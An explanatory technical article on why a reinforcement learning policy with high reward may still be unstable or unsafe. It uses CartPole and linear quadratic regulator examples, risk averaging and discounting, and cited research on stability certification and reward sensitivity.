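# Why high reward does not make a learned policy stable or safe

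## Reward, return and three separate tests of a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Over thousands or millions of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to make simulated animals run, swing up a real pendulum and drive simulated cars. Anyone who puts such an agent in charge of a machine also wants the machine to settle again after a knock and to keep away from places where it does damage. Training raises the reward the agent collects, but it may not produce either of these other properties.

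### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state.

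Training maximises the expected return. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial for researchers in both fields, write it as

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over every source of chance: the starting state, the environment's response and any randomness in the policy. The factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks rewards that lie further off. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and an endless stream of +1 is worth 100. Control engineers tend to flip the sign and minimise a cost, which comes to the same thing.

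The states enter this formula only through r. Two policies that collect the same rewards in the same order have the same return, however differently they move the machine.

An open-loop controller sends a machine a fixed list of actions, whatever the machine does. A policy reads the state before each action, and each action changes the state it reads next, so the policy and environment form a closed loop. Stability is a property of that loop, so the same policy can make one machine settle and another oscillate.

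### Effective, stable, unsafe

A policy is *effective* if it earns a high return under the test conditions, which include the reward function, the starting states, the episode length and the physics.

A policy is *stable* if the closed loop returns to the intended behaviour after a small disturbance of the state, without drift or growing oscillation. The textbook definition does not involve reward and starts from a target state $s^*$. Vernade and colleagues first require the target to be an equilibrium, meaning that a system that reaches it stays there. Formally, $f(s^*, \pi(s^*)) = s^*$, where $f$ gives the next state. The loop is stable if trajectories that start near $s^*$ remain near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Under random disturbances, the requirement only has to hold on average or with high probability.

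A policy is *unsafe* if it enters forbidden states, or states from which it can no longer avoid them, more often than is acceptable. For example, a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. People have to decide which states are forbidden and what frequency is acceptable, because the physics of the system determines neither.

A policy can pass or fail the tests of effectiveness, stability and safety separately. A controller that returns to the same spot after every push is stable, but it is unsafe if that spot is inside a forbidden zone. A parked robot is usually safe but rarely effective.

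Control engineers have long treated the three tests separately. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of sessions at the field's main conference. It states the task as minimising an objective J, puts the constraints on the state x and the control input u in a separate inequality, $g(x,u) \le 0$, and covers the certification of stability and constraint satisfaction in a separate part of the theory. Its overview of methods lists the closed-loop guarantees that each one brings. The entry for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from interaction without any knowledge of the dynamics, is "none intrinsic". This means the method provides no proof in advance that a policy will balance its pole, although many policies trained this way do.

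Part of the gap exists because reinforcement learning and control have different goals. Vernade and colleagues use the example of the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A reinforcement learning researcher rewards it for covering ground without prescribing a motion, whereas a control engineer would more often choose a motion for its six joints and check whether they track it. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) finds the same focus on reward in theoretical work, where results about learning from finite samples typically describe performance as discounted reward and do not address the stability of the closed loop.

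### Four ways to handle a pole on a cart

CartPole is a small simulated task widely used as a benchmark. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* gives the rules. A cart runs on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and at every step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each step earns +1. The episode ends early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart's centre passes 2.4 units from the middle; otherwise it stops after 500 steps, so the highest undiscounted return is 500. *Control-Optimized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Artificially Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Fivel, Rudman and Cohen, 2025) gives the track limit in metres and the step length as 0.02 seconds, so a full episode lasts 10 seconds.

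What follows is a constructed example; nobody trained these policies.

- Policy A keeps the pole upright and the cart near the middle.
- Policy B keeps the pole upright while the cart drifts to one side at 0.2 m/s. When the episode stops, the cart is 2.0 m from the middle. It would leave the track at 12 seconds.
- Policy C keeps the cart well inside the track but swings the pole steadily out to 10 degrees on either side, 2 degrees short of the limit.
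- A fourth "policy" locks the cart in place. The cart never goes near the end of the track, and the pole falls over.

| | Return | Effective? | Stable? | Safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, centred | 500 | yes | yes | yes |
| B, drifting | 500 | yes | no, the cart never comes back | for 12 seconds |
| C, swinging | 500 | yes | depends on the intended behaviour | yes, with 2 degrees to spare |
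| Locked cart | far below 500 | no | no, the pole falls | yes, if only the track counts |

Policy B looks odd but is physically possible. On a frictionless track, a cart moving at constant speed disturbs the pole no more than a cart at rest, so a policy can balance the pole without reading the cart's position. The standard reward provides no incentive to use that position until the cart reaches the 2.4 m limit.

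Discounting does not distinguish A, B and C, because they collect the same 500 rewards in the same order and therefore tie at every value of γ. Without the 500-step cap, balancing forever would be worth 100 at γ = 0.99, measured from the start, and policy B, which runs off the track after 600 steps, would be worth 99.76. The Farama Foundation also offers an optional reward of 0 per step and −1 on the step that ends the episode in failure. With the cap in place, all three policies tie under that rule too, at 0.

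Whether Policy C passes the stability test depends on the intended behaviour. It fails if the pole is meant to stay upright, because it never settles there, but it passes if a steady swing is good enough and C returns to the same swing after a push. An engineer should worry about its margin, the distance between what the policy does and the nearest limit. A push that adds 3 degrees at the top of the swing ends the episode, while the same push would barely affect Policy A.

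Learned policies drift too. Fivel and colleagues trained a CartPole agent with a simulated motor between its commands and the cart. They changed the reward so that a step earned nothing if the cart was more than 0.1 m from the middle, though the episode continued. In the 32nd round of training, the agent kept the pole up for all 4,000 steps, or 80 seconds, which would have earned a perfect score under the standard reward. Its revised score was about 240, because the cart was within 0.1 m of the middle for only about 6% of the time. About three rounds later, the score approached 4,000. This is one agent in one simulation, but it learned to balance the pole before it learned to stay near the middle, and the standard reward would have been the same at both stages. Under the revised reward, Policy B would score about 25 out of 500, because it would leave that range after half a second. Changing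 the reward therefore works, provided the designer has noticed what the original reward left out.

### Failures that testers count whatever the score

People who test trained agents already distinguish safety violations from low scores. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that searches for failing episodes, and defines two kinds of fault. An episode has a functional fault if it contains a state that breaks a stated requirement, "regardless of the accumulated reward", and a reward fault if its total reward falls below a chosen threshold. A driverless car commits a functional fault if it runs a stop sign, and a reward fault if it obeys every sign but arrives an hour late. Avoiding one kind of fault often makes the other more likely, since a car that stops at every sign takes longer to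 arrive.

For CartPole, the paper counts an episode as a safety violation if the cart goes beyond 2.4 units, but treats a pole tipping past 12 degrees as a normal ending. The locked cart therefore has a reward fault but no functional fault. Policy B has neither, provided the episode ends before the cart passes 2.4 units.

The simulation does not make this distinction, since both endings stop the episode and the reward. Farama Foundation describes the 2.4 line only as the point where the cart's centre reaches the edge of the display. The testers added the idea that a cart past the end of its track can cause damage. That idea clearly applies to hardware. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) ran a physical cart-pole built from standard industrial parts. They treat its end stops as a hard constraint, and hitting them would count as a process failure in a factory.

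A year later, the same group applied the 2.4 rule again in *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), a monitor that predicts violations while an agent is running. They tested it on an agent that kept the pole up for an average of 193 steps out of a possible 200, a return 3.5% below the maximum. That agent left the track in 99 of 1,000 test episodes. Their highway agent drove for an average of 29 steps out of 30 but hit another vehicle in 59 of 1,000 episodes, even though its reward included a penalty for collisions.

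Zolfagharian and colleagues used small networks and were testing a monitor rather than trying to build the best possible driver, so the rates don't show what more training could achieve. The return did reflect the violations, because leaving the track ends the episode and loses the reward for the remaining steps. But a failure late in an episode loses little reward, and the average spreads that loss over the nine in ten episodes that went well. A reader therefore couldn't infer the 99 violations from an average return of 193 out of 200.

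### Stable behaviour and stable training

Papers on reinforcement learning also use "stable" to describe smooth training. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026), a paper on software that chooses what a language model reads, defines a controller as stable over a stretch of training if its expected reward does not fall, apart from noise, as episodes accumulate. The paper adds that this is a much weaker claim than stability in the control engineer's sense. Training stability concerns the scores of a sequence of policies, while stability of behaviour concerns what the machine does after a push under one policy. A training curve that stays flat at 500 is completely stable in the training sense, whether the final policy is A or B.

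Lange and colleagues use the word both ways and measure the two things separately. For training, they plot the average cost per step. Within 120 episodes, each of five independent runs on the real cart-pole found a policy that swings the pole up and holds it there, with little difference between the runs. They judge the finished policies by how many steps the pole takes to come within 10 degrees of upright and stay there for good, and by its mean distance from upright afterwards. They don't use the cost for this because it is a design choice that varies between experiments.

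These measures would separate Policy C from Policy A, because Policy C's smooth swing to 10 degrees has a mean offset of a little over 6 degrees, while Policy A's is almost zero. They would not detect the problem with Policy B. Lange and colleagues compute them only from the pole's angle, and a claim of stability has to specify which variable settles.

Unstable behaviour can still spoil training. *MAD* (2025), on reinforcement learning under a stability constraint, points out that a policy with random initial weights may make the closed loop unstable, and that unstable responses during training can disrupt learning entirely. *KCRL* (2022) distinguishes this problem from the lack of a formal guarantee that the closed loop is stable after training has gone smoothly. It also explains that researchers often leave stability out of the problem statement because instability usually leads to high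 costs, so ordinary training discourages it indirectly. In CartPole, this indirect pressure works against a falling pole, which quickly ends the episode. It does not work against Policy B's drift, which does not reduce the reward for the first 12 seconds, because the episode lasts only 10.

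## Effective: what a high return shows and what it hides

Training computes a policy's expected return by adding up the rewards within each episode and averaging the totals over many episodes, using a fixed episode length and a fixed set of starting states. Summing, averaging and fixing these conditions each discard information that may matter for safety.

### Adding up an episode

Because a return is a sum of rewards, a gain at one moment can offset a danger at another. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points per parcel, loses 1 point per second, and loses 5 each time it passes within 10 cm of a person. A quiet route takes 40 seconds and scores 60. A shortcut through a crowd takes 20 seconds, causes three near misses and scores 65, so it ranks higher. A quiet route that took 35 seconds would also score 65, and nobody could distinguish it from the shortcut by the total.

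Discounting further reduces how much late dangers lower the return. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 at step 300 lowers it by only about 5 points.

### Averaging over episodes

Suppose a fast policy earns 1,000 in 99.9% of its episodes and crashes in the rest, earning 0, while a careful policy never crashes and always earns 995. The fast policy has the higher average return, at 999.

An extra penalty of P per crash lowers the fast policy's average by P/1,000, so the ranking reverses only when P exceeds 4,000, four times what a perfect episode earns. In general, if a policy crashes with probability p and otherwise earns G, and the careful alternative earns S, the penalty has to satisfy

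$$P > \frac{(1-p)\,G - S}{p}$$

The penalty at which the two policies tie is larger when crashes are rarer. It is 49,000 at one crash in 10,000 episodes and zero at one in 200.

The penalty for a crash should reflect the damage it does, and if that damage is worth less than 4,000, the fast policy is the right choice. But a crash lowers the original score by only 1,000, the reward the agent failed to collect, however much damage it does.

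A high average return limits how often a policy can crash. If no episode can earn more than 1,000 and every crashed episode earns 0, an average of 999 means at most 0.1% of episodes end in a crash. The careful policy's average of 995 would allow up to 0.5%, so anyone judging safety by these averages would rank the two policies in the wrong order. The limit is weaker when crashes come late. If a crashed episode still earns 950, an average of 999 allows a crash rate of up to 2%.

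The two policies' returns differ clearly in spread and shape. The standard deviation is zero for the careful policy and about 32 for the fast one. The fast policy's returns also have a skewness (a measure of asymmetry) of about −32 and a kurtosis (a measure of the weight of extreme outcomes) of about 1,000, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

### Averaging over people

When each episode is a different person, a policy can have a good average and still make some people worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four imaginary patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two points. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than they would have on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and harms patients in a quarter of the cases.

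Harm here means a worse outcome than the same patient would have had under a reference treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so the harm rate has to come from a statistical model. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, Li and colleagues' formula amounts to

$$\text{harm rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}}\right)$$

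where Δ is the treatment's average advantage, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the outcomes with the treatment and with the reference, ρ is the correlation between a patient's two possible outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The data do not determine ρ. Suppose a treatment helps by 0.5 on average and both standard deviations are 1. If ρ = 0, it harms 36% of patients. If ρ = 1, everyone gains exactly 0.5 and it harms nobody. Both cases produce the same data and the same average.

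To reduce harm, Li and colleagues subtract the estimated harm rate, multiplied by a weight β, from each outcome and train on the result. They tried this on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months, with four treatment combinations. A policy trained on outcomes alone reached an estimated outcome of 6.06 with a harm rate of 26.8%. With β = 3 and ρ = 0, the estimated outcome fell by 12% to 5.32, and the harm rate fell by more than half to 12.2%. With β = 7, they were 5.10 and 6.5%.

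The treatments recorded in the dataset did worse on both counts, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%. Maximising the average therefore reduced harm compared with past practice, though harm could have fallen much further. The harm figures are less certain than they look, because the results show 26.8% at all three values of ρ tested even though the formula depends on ρ. The results therefore don't show how much that figure could vary.

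### The horizon and the starting states

The drifting CartPole policy earned the maximum return because the episode ended before the cart left the track. The starting states also limit what a return measures. If every episode begins with the pole nearly upright, a good policy seldom encounters a pole leaning at 10 degrees, so its return would be almost the same whether it handled that lean well or badly.

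*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control task with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It proves that how well a controller trained by gradient descent performs from new starting states depends on how much the system explores from the starting states used in training.

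### Why many policies share the best return

Many policies may achieve the highest possible return. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it picks only actions with the highest $Q^*$. If two actions tie for the highest $Q^*$ in each of 20 states, there are more than a million optimal deterministic policies, plus those that choose randomly between tied actions.

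Pass-or-fail rewards create many ties because every way of passing gets the same reward. If a warehouse robot is rewarded only for arriving on time, a route with a metre of clearance ties with one that has a centimetre.

When several policies tie for the highest reward, other parts of training determine which one the agent learns. The initial weights influence which solution it finds first, and once it earns the maximum, the reward doesn't push it towards another. Exploration determines which alternatives it tries. The algorithm can also break ties. For example, developers of language models often penalise a model for moving away from its original version during reinforcement learning, and Xu (2025) points out in *The Policy Cliff* that this penalty favours the optimal policy closest to the original.

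Researchers can test how much these accidents matter by repeating the training with a new random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and later random choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed gave learning curves that did not overlap, so the runs differed in return as well as behaviour. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds each. On a behavioural measure called the dependence gap, the accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards. Six runs is a small sample, but it suggests that comparing rewards using one run each is risky.

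Even policies that behave identically in testing can respond differently when conditions change. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, collected policies that visit the same states and take the same actions but rely on different features of their input. Ensembles of these policies were more robust to changed conditions than the individual policies. An ensemble of exact copies would have done no better than a single copy, so the policies must have responded differently to the changes.

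### How a small change in reward can make the policy jump

Xu analyses how ties between actions affect the optimal policy when the reward changes slightly. If no reward changes by more than ε, no $Q^*$ value changes by more than ε/(1−γ). But the policy picks the action with the largest value, so when actions are tied, even the slightest change in reward can determine which one it picks.

The proof takes a state where actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ tie for best and the policy takes $a_1$.

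1. Raise the value of $a_2$ by ε and leave the other tied actions alone. Call the new values $Q_\varepsilon$.
2. Work backwards to the reward that would produce these values: $R_\varepsilon(s,a) = Q_\varepsilon(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} Q_\varepsilon(s',a')]$, where $s'$ is the next state.
3. This reward differs from the original by at most ε(1+γ), yet $a_2$ is now the only optimal action in that state, however small ε is.

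The policy therefore switches completely from $a_1$ to $a_2$. A policy that chose evenly among m tied actions would shift (m−1)/m of its probability, or half when m = 2. Conversely, Xu proves that the policy changes continuously if every state has a single best action under the given reward and all rewards close to it.

Exact ties may be rare outside pass-or-fail tasks, but near-ties can be almost as sensitive. The bound on the values implies that if the best action leads by a gap g, it stays best under any reward change smaller than g(1−γ)/2. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 1, that threshold is 0.005.

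The jump does not lower the return under the original reward, because the two actions tied, but it can affect whatever the reward leaves out. A bonus of 0.001 for turning left could move the warehouse robot from the wide route to the narrow one. A small bonus could equally move the robot back, and Xu presents small extra rewards as a way to break ties on purpose.

The theorems assume a discount factor below 1, compact sets of states and actions (closed and bounded, for ordinary numerical ranges), and rewards and transitions that vary continuously. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit meets the conditions on states, actions and rewards. The theorems also compare exactly optimal policies, which is a bigger simplification because real algorithms follow noisy estimates and stop short of the optimum. Xu acknowledges that the analysis does not capture this process.

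Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, an extra reward for choosing actions more randomly, removes the jumps. If the bonus has weight α, a reward change of ε shifts at most ε/(2α(1−γ)) of the policy's probability in any state. But with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, this bound allows all of the probability to shift when the reward changes by 0.002. A smoother policy also isn't necessarily safer. It gives equal probability to actions of equal value under the new objective, so if a robot has two equally valued routes and one is dangerous, it takes the dangerous one half the time.

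Most of the paper's evidence comes from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments. For a direct test, Xu trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles images and text, on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each kind. Two versions trained on the same data, with only a slight change to the safety reward model, scored very differently on safety and values benchmarks outside the training data. A third version, trained without about 200 ambiguous prompts, also differed considerably from the first.

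The paper does not give the size of the reward change or show how much two runs with the same reward would differ. The seed results in *Why2Speak* make the lack of that comparison a serious gap. Xu acknowledges in the appendix that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation. The theorem shows that optimal policies can jump, but it is still a hypothesis that such jumps explain the behaviour of trained language models.

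### Policies with equal returns and different neighbours

Training noise can change a policy even when the reward stays the same. To measure this, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, updated a trained policy separately with many random batches of data and recorded the return of each resulting policy. A wide spread in these returns means that a small change to the network's weights can ruin the policy. This spread differs from the one in the crash example, which came from running one fixed policy many times.

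They trained agents on four simulated walking and running tasks, with ten seeds per task and 60 million steps per agent. The baseline was PPO, a widely used algorithm with a second network, the critic, that predicts the average return. Jabs and colleagues replaced this critic with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and used its skewness or kurtosis as a penalty during training. The kurtosis penalty had the larger effects:

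| Task | Spread with PPO | Spread with kurtosis penalty | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 105.5 | 77.1 | −27% |
| HalfCheetah | 264.6 | 413.2 | +56% |
| Hopper | 234.3 | 57.8 | −75% |
| Walker2D | 799.4 | 196.1 | −75% |

The spread is the standard deviation of returns after an update, averaged over the ten seeds. Jabs and colleagues report that final returns remained comparable, so Walker2D policies with similar scores differed fourfold in how much one update could change those scores. Predicting the distribution without penalising its shape increased the Walker2D spread to 1,246.

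Their explanation is that the penalty helps where PPO's critic poorly tracks the returns after an update. The correlation between the critic's estimates and those returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, where the penalty backfired, and 0.20 on Walker2D. Four tasks are too few to establish this, and Ant and Hopper fit the explanation badly. Their correlations were almost the same (0.49 and 0.50), but the spread fell by 27% on one and 75% on the other.

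None of these measurements includes falls or collisions, and a narrower spread only means that the score is harder to disturb. The skewness penalty could even reduce safety. As printed, its formula subtracts the signed skewness from the estimated advantage of an action, so a tail of rare disasters, which makes the skewness negative, raises the estimate. Kurtosis is positive whichever side the tail is on, so the kurtosis penalty would lower the estimate for the fast policy that crashes once in a thousand episodes.

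## Stable: why the best policy for a reward may not settle

A policy can earn the best possible return and still never settle. Rudolf Kalman, a founder of modern control theory, warned in 1960 that engineers "tacitly and incorrectly" assumed that optimal control is always stable. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2022) quotes his warning and describes a later case of the same mistake. Process industries used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, for years before theorists worked out when it is stable. It worked because the engineers made the plans long enough. A discount factor shortens how far ahead a learned policy looks, and this alone can make the best policy unstable.

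### Lyapunov's test

The textbook definition of stability, which goes back to the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in 1892, is that a loop starting near its target stays near it. A stricter version, exponential stability, requires the distance to the target to shrink at least as fast as some fixed percentage per step.

Nobody can follow every trajectory forever, so Lyapunov's method checks asymptotic stability by looking for a function L of the state that behaves like energy in a system with friction. According to *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025), the target is asymptotically stable if there is a continuous L that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lowered by every step under the policy.

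A natural candidate is the total future cost J(x) that the policy expects from state x. If c(x) is the cost of the current step and x′ is the next state, then J(x) = c(x) + γJ(x′). Rearranging gives

$$J(x') - J(x) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,J(x) - c(x)}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, γ = 1 and the right-hand side is −c(x). J then falls at every step with a positive cost, so it is a Lyapunov function and the policy is stable. With γ below 1, J falls only if c(x) is larger than (1−γ)J(x), which is a weighted average of the costs of this step and all later ones. J may therefore not fall under a policy that puts off its costs.

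### How discounting can make the best controller diverge

The linear quadratic regulator shows how the best policy for a reward can fail to settle. The state follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, where u is the control input, and the controller minimises the sum of $\gamma^t(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t)$. The matrix Q weights the state's distance from the target, and R weights the control effort. The best controller has the form u = Kx, where K is called the gain.

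*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) removes the discount by rescaling the state:

1. Define $\tilde{x}_t = \gamma^{t/2} x_t$ and $\tilde{u}_t = \gamma^{t/2} u_t$. Each discounted cost becomes $\tilde{x}_t^\top Q \tilde{x}_t + \tilde{u}_t^\top R \tilde{u}_t$, with no discount factor.
2. The discount factor reappears in the dynamics, because $\tilde{x}_{t+1} = \sqrt{\gamma}\,(A\tilde{x}_t + B\tilde{u}_t)$.
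3. Under standard conditions, the best controller for an undiscounted cost stabilises the system it controls. Here that is the scaled system, so repeated multiplication by $\sqrt{\gamma}(A+BK)$ shrinks any deviation to zero.
4. The real machine follows A + BK, which is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. Nothing in the argument prevents its deviations from growing.

de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, state the last two steps as the reason why an optimal controller may fail to stabilise the machine. With γ = 0.8, the theory is consistent with deviations that grow by almost 12% a step. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.5%.

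For a constructed example, take a machine whose deviation from its target grows by 10% a step if nobody intervenes: $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t$. Each step costs $0.01x^2 + u^2$, so control effort is expensive compared with deviation. For one state and one input, the formulas in de Brusse and colleagues reduce to

$$P = 0.01 + \frac{1.21\,\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}, \qquad K = -\frac{1.1\,\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}$$

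where $Px^2$ is the lowest achievable cost from state x. At γ = 0.8, the positive solution is P = 0.098, which gives K = −0.080. The loop then follows $x_{t+1} = 1.02x_t$, so the best controller lets the deviation grow by 2% a step. At γ = 0.99, the gain is −0.218 and each step multiplies the deviation by 0.88.

The table gives scores for these two controllers and two others, all starting from x = 1. The cost of a controller with gain K is $(0.01+K^2)/(1-\gamma(1.1+K)^2)$ if the denominator is positive, and infinite otherwise.

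| Controller | Gain | Deviation after each step | Cost at γ = 0.8 | Cost at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for γ = 0.8 | −0.080 | × 1.02 | 0.098 | infinite |
| Barely stable | −0.110 | × 0.99 | 0.102 | 0.744 |
| Best for γ = 0.99 | −0.218 | × 0.88 | 0.153 | 0.250 |
| No control | 0 | × 1.10 | 0.313 | infinite |

At γ = 0.8, the diverging controller scores more than a third better than the one that brings the machine back quickly. This is because the diverging controller's deviation takes 35 steps to double, and by then a cost counts for only 0.04% of the same cost now. The Lyapunov test detects the divergence. At x = 1, the current step costs 0.016, which is less than the weighted average of current and future costs (0.020), so J rises.

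At γ = 0.8, the barely stable controller has a cost less than 5% higher than that of the best controller, which is unstable. A designer who cared about stability could accept that small increase, but training on this cost alone would never favour the stable controller.

### A controller that destabilises a stable machine

In the example above, the machine was unstable to begin with and the controller did too little. de Brusse and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the machine settles by itself and the best controller makes it diverge. Their system has

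$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -0.97 & 0 \\ 3.88 & 0.97 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad Q = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix}, \quad R = 5$$

With no control, deviations eventually shrink by 3% a step. Under the optimal policy, the system is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12.

This happens because, with these matrices, a push of size u lowers the second state by u at the next step but also raises the first state by 2u. One step later, the first state adds 3.88 times its value to the second, so the push contributes 7.76u. A controller that gives little weight to later costs pushes anyway whenever the second state is too high, and so keeps adding to the deviation it is meant to remove. If γ is almost zero, the controller barely acts and the machine settles on its own. The controller also avoids the push when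 γ is large enough for the cost two steps ahead to outweigh the immediate gain.

de Brusse and colleagues then looked for stabilising controllers in the range where the optimal one fails. The stabilising controller whose gain is closest to the optimal gain cost less than 0.1% more than the optimum from the starting state (1, 1), and they report similar results from 16 other starting states. Another design method, which minimises a guaranteed upper bound on the cost, gave controllers that cost up to 30% more. In this system, the difference in cost between a loop that settles and one that diverges can be far too small to notice in a noisy estimate of the return.

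### Choosing a discount factor close to 1

The main reply to these examples is that 0.8 and 0.12 are unusually low discount factors. De Brusse and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Postoyan and colleagues that the optimal controller is stable whenever γ is close enough to 1, provided that some controller can stabilise the system and that any motion that does not die out by itself affects the cost.

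How close γ has to be depends on the system and the prices in the cost. For $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t$ with a above 1 and a cost of $qx^2 + u^2$, the optimal loop is stable exactly when

$$\gamma > \frac{a-1}{q + a(a-1)}$$

The threshold is 5/6 for the constructed example, and increasing the deviation penalty from 0.01 to 1 lowers the threshold to 0.09. Long and colleagues discuss another example from Postoyan's paper, with a = 2 and q = 1, where the threshold is 1/3.

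The threshold is always below 1/a. At γ = 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, only a machine whose deviations grow by about 1% a step or less can be at risk in this one-dimensional setting. Growth of 1% a step can still be fast if the steps are short. At 50 steps a second, it is about 64% a second, and at 500 steps a second, deviations multiply by almost 150 in a second. An engineer who speeds up a controller without raising γ also shortens its planning horizon in real time.

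A high discount factor cannot make up for a cost that fails the second condition. For example, the drifting CartPole policy ties with the centred one at every γ. Engineers also sometimes have reasons to keep γ low. De Brusse and colleagues mention tasks whose purpose determines γ, and learning problems where a smaller γ makes better use of limited data.

For nonlinear systems, the guarantees are weaker. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) shows that, for suitably chosen constraints, the optimal undiscounted policy also solves the stabilisation problem. With γ below 1, the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to make the loop converge from every starting state, and even local stability needs extra conditions. A system under constant random disturbance cannot stay exactly at its target, so *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025)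 studies conditions under which it keeps returning to a region around the target. This guarantee depends partly on the discount factor.

Designers can also build stability into the cost function. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a known energy-like function V and penalizes both the current value of V and any step on which V falls too slowly. It proves that the optimal discounted policy is then locally exponentially stable, under assumptions such as a finite and continuous optimal cost. The result supports the view that a good enough reward can produce stability, but the designer needs a suitable V before training.

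Another approach is to raise γ during training. At a low enough γ, below 0.826 in the constructed example, the scaled system is stable even without control. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* describes methods that start with such a γ, improve the controller, raise γ a little and repeat until the controller stabilises the real system. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) extends this approach to controllers that observe measurements of the machine rather than its full state.

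### Checking a policy after training

Many trained policies are stable even though their training did not guarantee it. Long and colleagues certified the stability of individual policies trained on common benchmarks. They took the cost function that a standard algorithm had learned, added a correction from a second neural network, and required the sum to fall on average over several steps rather than at every step.

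The wait-and-average rule matters because the stricter test rejects many stable loops. In the example with a threshold of 1/3, the older method certifies stability only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this to 0.623, and longer averages bring it closer to 1/3. de Brusse and colleagues found a similar gap in their two-dimensional system, where the loop is stable for γ above 0.12 but the test based on J alone succeeds only when γ is at least 0.97. A policy that fails one of these tests may therefore still be stable, and an engineer has to try a better test or look for a trajectory that diverges.

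### When training misses a stable optimum

Even if the best policy is stable, the algorithm may learn another one. Many algorithms first learn the cost function J and then derive the policy from it. They adjust J until it satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the cost of a state equals the cost of the best next step plus the discounted cost of the state that follows. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that in continuous state spaces this equation can have many solutions.

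For a linear system with n state variables, there are at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions under standard conditions, and only one gives a stable loop. A system with four state variables, such as a pole on a cart, has at least 70. With discounting, at most one solution gives a stable loop. The constructed example has two solutions at γ = 0.99. P = 0.250 gives the stable controller in the table, while P = −0.040 gives a loop whose deviation grows by 15% a step.

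The second solution cannot be a valid cost, because no step costs less than zero. But an algorithm that only checks whether J satisfies the equation cannot rule it out, and You and colleagues found that learning can converge to unstable solutions of this kind. Their remedy is a network that can represent only positive costs.

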